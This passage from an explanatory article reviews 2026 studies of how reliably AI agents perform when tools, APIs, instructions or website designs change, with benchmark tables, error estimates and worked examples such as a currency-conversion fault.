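GPT-4o's rewordings may account for part of the loss. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and one of its rewordings names Paris, which makes the question easier. If GPT-4o could reveal part of an answer, it could also drop a detail that the agent needed, and GAIA accepts only an answer that matches the correct one almost exactly.

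### Robust but still inconsistent

Robustness to changed formats is only part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages robustness with consistency (whether repeated runs give the same outcome, with similar steps and similar resource use) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success). The score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

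Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a robustness of 0.95 on GAIA and a consistency of 0.61. The researchers compute the outcome part of consistency for each task from the share of runs that succeed, p:

$$C=(2p-1)^2$$

An agent's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. GPT-5.5's average consistency score on GAIA is 0.60 when nothing changes between runs.

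A company that gives GPT-5.5 a renamed API should therefore expect the model to behave roughly as it did before, including being unpredictable. The model's reliability may carry over well and still be too low for unsupervised work.

Defenders of the view can answer that better models will also fix inconsistency, because an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep setting harder ones. Their results also show little sign of steady progress toward perfect consistency, since smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways.

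### One agent in four new programs

Renaming fields leaves most of an interface unchanged. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) went much further. They tested a computer-use agent, which sees screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard, on four programs they had just written. They entered the agent in four competitions at workshops of ECCV, a computer-vision conference. The tasks came from embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical spaces. Each program displayed such a space or a video and provided controls for it.

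The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, two of Google's smaller models. It had the same instructions, harness and available actions in all four competitions.

| Competition | Task | Place | Score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a scanned room needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.88 | 21.45 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the moving objects that a phrase describes throughout a video | 2nd | 86.72 | 90.81 |
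| DialNav | Reach a destination by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.26 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Reach a described destination in a 3D scene | 6th | 87.30 | 90.70 |

Each competition used its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. In VLNVerse, which had 74 entries, the score is the percentage of attempts that ended within three meters of the destination.

The Gemini models can't have practiced on these programs, yet the agent was still able to navigate all four. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this to skills it already used on ordinary software, such as locating a target, clicking on it precisely and exploring. This is what we would expect if the optimistic view is right, since a model that knew only the layouts of particular programs would have had little to help it.

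But the researchers built the software for the agent, so they could give it every control it needed, put those controls on the screen and explain them in the instructions. Software that a company has developed over 20 years for its own staff is rarely this easy for an agent to use.

The programs also did much of the specialized work. In OpenSUN3D, the agent clicked on a drawer handle and other models inside the program outlined it. Aggarwal and Welleck's program included one such model fine-tuned on SceneFun3D, the dataset used for the competition's tasks. The MeViSv2 program used SAM 3, a separate model that outlines objects and follows them through a video. In DialNav, another model played the guide. Without a test of the same components under a simpler controller, the placings can't show how much the agent contributed. They also don't include a score for the same agent in familiar software,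 so they can't show whether its reliability fell.

Another experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface. On a subset of the tasks from each competition, they gave the same model the same operations through a text API instead of a screen. The screen version scored higher in VLNVerse (85.2 to 83.9) and OpenSUN3D (28.1 to 26.7), while the API version scored higher in DialNav (67.4 to 63.4) and MeViSv2-Text (95.8 to 94.6).

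Replacing a screen with a text API is a far larger change than renaming a field, but the difference never exceeded four points in either direction. This is better evidence for the optimistic view than the prizes, although the results have no margins of error and both interfaces came from the agent's designers. Desktop applications not designed for agents would be a harder test.

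## The case that reliability must be measured in each environment

The tests in which capable models kept most of their reliability covered few environments: an airline's booking system, a set of web questions and four programs that researchers had built for their own agent. A buyer usually has different software. On a third reading of the evidence, the buyer can't use results from other environments to predict how reliable an agent will be. Neither an agent's score on unaltered tasks nor its general capability predicts how much reliability it will lose when something changes, and an agent that is robust in one environment may be fragile in another.

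The argument is that agents have particular weaknesses, and which ones matter depends on the environment. If a model handles renamed functions well but treats every document it opens as accurate, it would do well in a booking system whose database holds only current reservations. In a law firm whose folders mix final memos with old drafts, it would often rely on the wrong one. An average of the two results would misstate its reliability in both places.

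### Ten models on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues designed AgentPerturb to compare such losses. They ran ten models in one harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and can earn partial credit. Toolathlon tasks are long and span several software applications, and each run either passes or fails.

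The researchers altered one of four things in each task: the user's request, the written procedure, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool contract (the names, descriptions and arguments of the tools). They removed something the agent needed, added irrelevant material, or inserted an error. This produced 12 altered versions of each task, so each model made 25 unaltered runs and 300 altered runs on each benchmark. When a removal made a task impossible to finish, the agent could ask a simulated user for the missing information.

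| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Relative drop | Toolathlon, unaltered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
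| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

The capability index is a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On average, scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best unaltered score on APEX-Agents and the largest drop, from 88.0 to 47.0, so a buyer who chose by that score would have picked the most fragile model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same developer and one point higher on the capability index, lost only 4.4%. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max tied at 64.0, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much.

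The models' robustness ranking also changed between benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least robust of the ten on APEX-Agents but the fourth most robust on Toolathlon. The rank correlation between the two sets of drops is 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

### How much of the loss comes from tools

Nine of the 12 versions did not change the tool contract, so the average drops mostly reflect changes other than unfamiliar tools. Xu and colleagues break the results down by the target of the change for five of the models. Changes to the written procedure did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while omitting part of the user's request did by far the most harm on Toolathlon.

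The researchers examined individual edits to the tool contract for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description, for example to claim falsely that it opens only certain types of file, lowered success by 21.1 points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. The researchers suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

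The fourfold difference comes from very few runs. The model lost a net four of 19 tasks after descriptions were rewritten, one of 19 after removals and one of 23 after additions. Across all 67 edits to the tool contract, its score fell about 10 points, nearly the same as its overall fall of 9.9 points on APEX-Agents. Changes to tools therefore hurt this model about as much as other changes did.

The edits were also a harsher test than most software updates. Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote them to make changes that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice, whereas a company that updates its API normally tries to describe the API correctly.

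The researchers read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. Twenty-seven of the runs contained no remark that anything might be wrong, and none contained any suspicion about the model's instructions, context or tools. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in the answer.

One APEX-Agents task is to calculate how much value an acquisition creates. The correct answer is $5,871.6 million, which is the target's earnings ($466 million) times the difference between the buyer's valuation multiple (17.1) and the purchase multiple (4.5). The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes but left it in two places in the slides. The agent didn't look for the number or ask for it. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported the purchase price, $2,097.0 million, as the value created.

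The 20 audited Toolathlon runs account for that model's whole net loss on Toolathlon. The ten audited APEX-Agents runs account for little of its much larger loss on APEX-Agents, because a fall of 41 points over 300 runs is equivalent to losing full credit on 123 of them. Most of that drop must have come from runs outside the audit, perhaps ones that still earned partial credit.

Changed inputs can also make agents use more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) even when they succeed. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after the alterations, and the model completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. Median token use barely changed, and the increase came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating steps without making progress. Successful runs with errors in the tool contract used the most tokens.

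### How much 25 tasks can show

Each model attempted each unaltered task once, so every relative drop in the table depends partly on luck in those 25 runs. GLM-5.2 completed four of the 25 unaltered Toolathlon tasks. If it had completed three, its drop would have been 40.8% instead of 55.6%.

Repeated runs of other agents give an idea of the noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. It averaged 23.9%, close to the average on Toolathlon, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between attempts. With 25 tasks instead of 500, that becomes 6.3 points, about as large as the average fall on Toolathlon (6.6 points). For 300 altered runs it is 1.8 points. The error in a relative drop is then roughly

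$$\frac{P}{C}\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_C}{C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s_P}{P}\right)^2}=\frac{18.4}{25.0}\sqrt{\left(\frac{6.3}{25.0}\right)^2+\left(\frac{1.8}{18.4}\right)^2}\approx 0.20$$

where C and P are the scores before and after the change and s is the standard deviation of each. An error of 20 percentage points is larger than the actual spread of the ten Toolathlon drops, which have a standard deviation of 14. Chance could therefore explain all the differences between models on that benchmark.

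Luck can't explain the spread in scores on APEX-Agents. The scores are higher, and the same calculation with a stronger agent from that study gives an error of about 6 points, while the spread is 17 points. The 42-point gap between the two DeepSeek models is far too wide to be luck.

If the Toolathlon order is mostly noise, it would hardly correlate with the APEX-Agents order even if robustness carried over perfectly. Ten models are also too few, because a measured correlation of 0.05 is then compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. Xu and colleagues have shown that unaltered scores can badly mislead a buyer, but not that robustness in one environment is useless for predicting robustness in another.

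### Larger samples

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, reduced this noise with 17,280 runs. They rewrote software projects without changing what the code does, for instance by swapping the branches of an if-statement or inserting code that never runs. Four models in two harnesses then tried to fix bugs in the projects, with 20 runs on each original project and 20 on rewritten versions of it.

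Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one harness and 5.2 in the other on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another in the same harness. The researchers conclude that no ranking of models by robustness holds across harnesses or benchmarks. These results support measuring reliability in each environment better than AgentPerturb's rankings do, but the two contrasts are the most striking of many, and the study altered code rather than tools. The losses were also small. Only six of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark showed a statistically clear drop, and three tasks caused about two-thirds of the largest drop.

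A model that withstands tool faults well in one environment may not do so in another. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each task four times while tools failed or returned incomplete, false or irrelevant results. They tuned this noise to hurt a strong reference model, so the average loss of 20.8%, which also includes noise in users' requests, doesn't show how much ordinary faults would lower performance. The order of the models is more useful. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between models' relative drops under tool noise is 0.65 for τ²-bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks in which agents serve a simulated user over many steps, but only about 0.04 for τ²-bench and a set of search questions.

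Robustness may therefore carry over only between similar environments. This claim is weaker than the view that reliability must be measured in each environment, but more useful to a buyer who can find a benchmark resembling their own software. The correlations are rough, because several models appear twice, with extended reasoning on and off, and the drops on search questions differ little between models.

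### Whether capability protects

In AgentPerturb, the three most capable models lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost 27% and 35%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between capability and robustness is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but with ten models only one above about 0.65 would be. Averaging each model's two drops raises the correlation to 0.47, as one would expect if noise were hiding a real relation.

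Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. But in their τ²-bench tests with tool noise, six of the eight models tested in both modes lost a smaller share of their successes with reasoning turned on, which is evidence against that conclusion. Capability probably helps on average, but the average is a poor guide to a particular model, as the DeepSeek pair shows.

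Greater capability can even make an agent less reliable in some environments. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, gave five OpenAI models an error message about an expired login. When the message stated only the cause, GPT-6 Astra logged in again and completed 75% of the tasks. When the message also included a terminal command, which a human developer could run but these agents could not, the model completed only 6%, although it still had a working login tool. The same change lowered the older GPT-5.5's completion rate by 18 points, compared with 69 for GPT-6 Astra. Xu and Wu think that newer models may give more weight to written instructions. That would be an advantage in most software but a serious weakness where the error messages are written for someone else.

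Past success in the same software can also be a disadvantage. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that after an unannounced change to poorly documented tools, agents with experience of the old version succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 63% for agents new to the tools.

### What carries over between benchmarks

The view also holds that success elsewhere doesn't predict success here. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. They separated the differences between models that persist everywhere from those tied to one benchmark, one harness or a combination. On the scale of log-odds, the four standard deviations are 0.78, 0.52, 0.36 and 0.55. Squaring them gives the general part as a share of the total:

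$$\frac{0.78^2}{0.78^2+0.52^2+0.36^2+0.55^2}\approx 0.46$$

When one model beats another on a single benchmark in a single harness, a little under half of the variation behind such results is general, and the rest may disappear in other software.

But part of an agent's performance is general, and testing on several benchmarks helps identify it. Hardy and colleagues' estimate of this general part, pooled across benchmarks, correctly ordered about nine in ten pairs of models on four other agent benchmarks, compared with about three in four for a simple average of scores. These comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models each. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks, in which the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the design did. For coding, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports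 that estimates of the agent's ability and the task's difficulty usefully predict success on new tasks and for new pairings of model and harness.

A buyer can therefore use results from elsewhere to shortlist models. Those results are much less help in predicting how many more errors a chosen agent will make after a particular change, so the buyer has to test for that. With the run-to-run noise of the Qwen3-32B example, running 25 tasks once before the change and once after would measure the difference with a standard error of about 9 points. Running each task 20 times before and 20 times after would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

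The evaluations that Hardy and colleagues analyzed cost over $47,000 for about 30,000 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs might cost around $1,600, which most businesses can afford. Knowing when to test is harder, because a supplier may change an API without telling the buyer.

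## Whether the agent can tell that a tool has changed

If a supplier changes an API without telling the buyer, the agent that calls it might still notice. The evidence looks contradictory. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents kept about 97% of their successes when tool calls failed at random, but in other studies capable models lost half or more of theirs.

The studies may disagree because they test different faults. If so, agents cope when a change raises an error and a second attempt works, but fail when the result looks normal or when they need a new plan.

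Suppose an agent has to convert a $1,000 invoice into euros and email the total to the accounts department. The correct rate is 0.8 euros to the dollar, so the total is €800. If the currency tool returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable", the agent can call it again, get the rate and send the total. If it returns "410 Tool Permanently Removed", calling it again won't help, and the agent has to find another currency tool, convert through pounds with two other tools, or stop and tell the user.

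Now suppose the tool returns 1.25, which is the rate from euros to dollars. The number is in the right field and format, and the agent emails a total of €1,250. A second call might return 0.8, but nothing prompts the agent to make one. If the tool returns 1.25 every time, a second call would seem to confirm the wrong rate. An agent that knows roughly what a dollar is worth could still catch this error, but it would need another source to catch a wrong rate of 0.79.

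### Errors and corrupted results in the same tasks

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this explanation with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The tasks are divided equally among four structures. The simplest is a single chain of 5 to 7 calls in which no tool has a substitute. In the second, the agent can replace a failed step directly with an equivalent one. In the third, whole sequences of calls can replace one another. The fourth combines several such choices in tasks of 8 to 15 calls.

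The researchers ran every task without a fault and then with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an error or a corrupted result, either on the first call only or on every call. They placed the fault on a tool the agent needed whichever route it chose, so the agent encountered a fault in most runs.

Their main measure, the recovery rate, is the share of runs meeting a fault in which the agent found a valid way around it. For a fault on the first call only, that means calling again. For a lasting fault it means taking another route or, if there is none, stopping and reporting the problem. These are the averages for nine models whose instructions warned them that tools might fail:

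| Recovery rate | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Corrupted result | 28% | 18% |

The results support both parts of the explanation. Replacing the error with a corrupted result lowered recovery by 54 points when a retry would have worked, and making a visible error permanent lowered it by 43 points.

Zhu and colleagues had a language model write the corrupted results and told it to make each one detectable by common sense. A price might be negative, a list with a stated count of ten might be empty, or a request for Beijing's weather might return Tokyo's. The exchange rate of 1.25 would be detectable in this way, but the rate of 0.79 would not. Agents therefore accepted results that a careful person would have questioned, and real systems also produce errors that even a careful person would miss.

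The agents' instructions strongly affected how often they questioned the results. The next table gives success rates, in percent, with the standard instructions and with the added warning.

| Model | No fault | Error once | Error always | Corrupted once | Corrupted always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| with warning | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
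| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| with warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 34.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| with warning | 68.0 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 19.8 |

With the warning, a one-time error barely lowered these three models' scores. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points to errors that a second call would have fixed, so an agent may not recover even when the error is visible and a retry would work.

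The standard instructions may have lowered the scores. They tell the agent to complete every part of the task and never to "substitute a tool result with internal knowledge", but an agent needs internal knowledge to see that a price of −$50 is wrong. They also don't mention stopping, which is the only right response to a permanent fault in a single-chain task. The warning tells the agent to check whether results make sense and to stop if a step is impossible. Instructions in business software are often more like the standard ones, so the lower scores are still relevant, but they partly measure how literally a model follows instructions.

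Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recovery improves much more slowly with model size than ordinary success does. Across six open-weight models, ordinary success rose by 17.85 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the recovery rate rose by 4.88 points. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the six models come from four developers and differ in many other ways. The only two from the same generation, Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, performed almost identically with the standard instructions. They succeeded on 41.5% and 42.0% of tasks without faults, and their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. By contrast, one paragraph of instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with one-time corrupted results by 36 points.

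### When a retry is not enough

How well an agent handles a permanent error depends on what it has to do instead. With the standard instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 68% of permanent errors in ToolMaze when it could directly replace the failed step. It recovered from 38% when it had to choose among whole sequences of calls, and from 30% in the longest tasks. In single-chain tasks, where it should have stopped, it stopped only 14% of the time.

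*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made replanning harder still. Agents had to solve 327 retail tasks using a catalog of 1,665 tools, but saw only the tools their searches returned. The researchers then replaced tools on the solution paths with broken or misleading ones, always leaving at least one path open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks with no path blocked, about 30% with one path left, and 11.36% when that path was the longest. The last drop comes from the length of the remaining path, since tools broke in the same ways in both settings.

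Silent failures again lowered performance the most. Liu and colleagues compared tools that returned an error, tools that returned a useless value and tools that did a related but different job. All the models tested this way scored lowest with the useless values, even though some of those values were absurd, such as a refund status of "tuna". In runs that mixed the three types, agents passed the value from a silently failed tool to a later call 42.2% of the time, but they never passed on an error message.

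Agents also fail for reasons other than missing a fault. In failed runs with blocked paths, they often made calls that brought them no closer to the answer. Before 71.1% of those calls, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. The figure was 78.0% when no path was blocked, so agents also chose badly when they had no new fault to detect. When the researchers told agents that had stopped with a wrong answer to keep exploring, up to five times per task, most models gained less than five points.

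The models also failed in different ways. Leaving aside formatting errors, GPT-5.4 said that it could not find the answer in about 81% of its failed runs with blocked paths, even though it had been told that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered with a wrong value from a tool in 66% of its failures. A store clerk who is told that a refund amount could not be found can look it up, but one who is given a wrong amount may pass it on to the customer.

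Agents can struggle even when they only need to switch to another tool. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message that gave no reason. Over a 90-turn session, the working group changed up to three times without notice, while the tool descriptions stayed the same.

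The design borrows from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ye split each session into copies at turn 40. After the split, the working group stayed the same in some copies, and in others it changed to an earlier one or to one that had never worked before. The table shows the share of turns completed after the split.

| Model | Same group | Earlier group | New group |
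|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model completed fewer turns when it had to adopt the new group of tools, although the failures were visible and the fix was simple. The three weaker models often settled into a routine that left out the working tools. GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it called several groups at once. Only about a quarter of its calls after the change went to the new group, but one successful call was enough to complete a turn. Calling several groups at once is harmless when the tools look up free slots, but it could mean booking or paying twice when they make bookings or payments.

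Ye then told the models to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. He measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares together, so an agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but had little effect on MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32). The two stronger models could evidently switch, but didn't do so consistently without the instruction.

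### When the documentation is out of date

An API update often leaves a tool working but makes its description wrong. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this specification drift in *Beyond Function Calling* and include it as one of five hazards in their benchmark, ToolBench-X. Its 1,106 tasks all remain solvable, and most need about four tools. The averages below are calculated from the published scores of 12 models.

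| Hazard | Example | GPT-5.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A value arrives with a unit attached | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Specification drift | A field has a new name, type or unit | 51.8% | 42.3% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Conflicting sources | Two tools disagree | 35.0% | 31.9% |
| Invocation error | An argument gets lost on the way to the tool | 28.3% | 26.0% |

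GPT-5.4 had the best score of the 12 on specification drift, 51.8%, and still failed nearly half of those tasks. The category combines changes an agent can see with ones it can't. If the currency tool's `rate` field becomes `fx_rate`, the agent sees the new name in the reply, but if an `amount` field switches from dollars to cents, the reply looks the same as before. Tian and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately, so it isn't clear which kind caused the failures.

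The scores for the different hazards don't fit the explanation well. Timeouts and similar failures are easy to detect, and a retry is one of the intended remedies, yet 11 of the 12 models scored lower on them than on specification drift. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this, since the researchers assigned each hazard only to tasks that it suited. Some of these failures also require a fallback tool instead of a retry. Still, an average score of 32.6% means that the models handled them poorly. After the first failed call, agents most often called the same tool again, and models that did so more often were not consistently more accurate.

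A further experiment supports the idea that diagnosis is the main difficulty. On 200 of the tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points lower with the hazards than without them. After a model failed, the researchers told it what was wrong with the tools and let it try again, which recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the loss. Ten more rounds without this explanation added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with the explanation and 52.0% with the extra rounds alone. The models could therefore fix most of the failures once they knew the cause, including failures that came with an error message, since an agent may see that a call failed without knowing why.

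Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, included a similar hazard under the name schema drift, but his results say little about it. He describes an agent's reliability as a surface:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$$

This is the average chance that an agent completes a task in all of k runs when the request has been reworded with strength ε and tools fail at a rate set by λ. Unlike separate tests, it shows the combined effect of repeated runs, rewording and tool faults. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with k = 2, the value fell from 96.9% with neither rewording nor faults to 84.0% at the highest levels of both that Gupta tested.

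Schema drift made up 15% of the faults in Gupta's mix, and about 17.5% of calls had a fault, so drift affected fewer than 3% of calls. He gives no separate score for it and notes only that its errors spread through later calls, as one would expect of a silent fault. He tested some other faults separately, with 80 runs each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits, where a service rejects calls that come too fast.

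The 20 tasks were also short, averaging two to five calls depending on the field, and both models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024. The high scores therefore show that even old models could complete easy tasks despite occasional faults, but not how current agents handle a changed API.

### What else separates the studies

The explanation works best within ToolMaze, where the tasks, models and harness stay the same and only the fault changes. Between studies, much of the gap comes from how often agents meet a fault at all. Let e be the share of runs that meet one and r the share of those in which the agent recovers. If every unrecovered fault ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded, then

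$$\text{robustness ratio}\approx 1-e(1-r)$$

In Rabanser and colleagues' test, agents saw 2.1% of their calls fail, so about 19% of ten-call runs would include at least one fault (1 − 0.979¹⁰). An agent that recovered from 81% of faults, ToolMaze's rate for one-time errors, would then have a robustness ratio of 0.96, close to the measured 0.97. Even an agent that recovered from only 18% of faults, the average for permanently corrupted results, would score 0.84. If every run included a fault, the same two agents would score 0.81 and 0.18. A robustness ratio near 1 can therefore mean that faults were rare, so a buyer can't apply it to a permanent change that affects every run.

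Differences between models can't account for the gap. GPT-5.5 had a robustness ratio for faults of 1.00 on both of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks but 0.45 in ToolMaze. With ToolMaze's standard instructions, its success rate fell from 70.0% without faults to an average of 31.2% across the four kinds of fault.

The harness may account for some of it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a flaw in ToolMaze's harness. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the history, so the model later treated the others as if they had run too. This could make an agent skip a necessary step, whether or not a fault was present. Zhu and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of fault are still fairly reliable, because the flaw was present in all of them, but their absolute success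 rates may be too low, especially for models that often make several calls at once.

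## Redesigned and faulty websites

A website's owner can move the search box, add a pop-up or replace the whole layout overnight. The agent gets no new description of the site, so it has to infer the change from the page. Tests partly support the expectation that agents fail more often the more a site changes, but some barely visible changes do more harm than a new layout.

### How an agent sees a page

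A harness can present a page to an agent in four ways. HTML is the page's source code. The accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers, is a condensed list of the page's contents, with entries such as `[7] link 'HomePage', clickable`. A screenshot shows what a person would see. A marked screenshot adds a numbered box around each element the agent can use.

A redesign affects accessibility trees and screenshots differently. Suppose a shop moves its search box from the top of the page to the bottom. The same text field then appears further down the accessibility tree, but it may be missing from a screenshot, which covers only the part of the page on the screen. New colors and fonts change every screenshot but not the tree. If the shop hides the search box until someone clicks an icon, the agent needs an extra step with either input.

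### The same tasks in six designs

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five follow successive eras of the web, and the sixth is a minimal design. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every design. One goal is to order the cheapest available nuts and report the confirmation code. They used 128 goals for training and tested agents on the other 103, with three runs each.

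People succeeded on 97.1% of the goals in every design. They first tried each goal in one randomly chosen design, then retried the goals they had failed, and some harder ones, in all six designs. The identical scores show that the tasks are feasible in every design, but not that the designs are equally convenient, because a slow, irritating search still counts as a success.

The next table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six designs for three small models that can read both text and images. The researchers had not trained any of them on these sites.

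| Model | Accessibility tree | Marked screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 19.4–27.5% | 2.6–21.4% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 9.4–16.5% | 1.3–12.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15.2–21.7% | 7.4–14.8% |

Across six designs, Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores varied by 8.1 points when it read the page as a text tree and by 18.8 points when it looked at marked screenshots. Since the model and the goals were the same, the difference must come from how it saw the page. With this many runs, chance alone could easily produce a 6-point gap between the best and worst designs, but not an 18.8-point gap. The redesigns may therefore have lowered the text-reading agent's scores very little.

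Gemma-3 12B complicates this result because its two spreads are almost the same size, 6.5 and 7.4 points. In relative terms, marked screenshots still look worse, because its score halved between the best and worst designs with them but fell by 30% with the tree. Plain screenshots can't settle the question, because Qwen-3 VL 8B completed only 0.6% of tasks with them and its score had little room to fall.

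With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B did worst on the oldest design (2.6%) and best on the fourth (21.4%), but managed only 14.2% on the modern one. The modern design's pop-up advertisements and hidden search box evidently outweighed any advantage of familiarity, even though models have probably seen more sites like it in training.

### Training on one design

Next, Ishmam and Marino trained agents on recorded runs from a single design. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen-3 4B, a small text model that read the accessibility tree. Designs 1 to 5 are ordered from the oldest to the modern one, and design 6 is the minimal one.

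| Trained on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Design 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Designs 1–5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on design 1, the old site, the agent scored one point higher on that design, which is within the noise, and nine points lower on design 5, the modern site, a drop of more than three standard errors. This resembles the agents that trained on fixed action names and then did worse with new ones, except that here the whole page changed.

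Ishmam and Marino conclude that the agent fails more as a website changes more. The agent's score falls at every step from design 1 to design 5. It is higher on design 6 (12.9) than on design 5 (9.7), but design 6 doesn't represent a later era, so it has no natural place in the sequence. The loss compared with the untrained model is largest on design 6, at 10.1 points.

The other agents give weaker support. The researchers trained three models separately on design 1 and design 5, producing six agents, and only the one described above declined steadily. Qwen-3 4B trained on design 5 did better on design 2 than on designs 3 and 4, which are closer to design 5. However, five of the six agents scored lowest on the design furthest from the one they were trained on. So a very large redesign is probably worse than a small one, but the results are too inconsistent to predict the effect of a medium-sized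 one.

### Training on several designs
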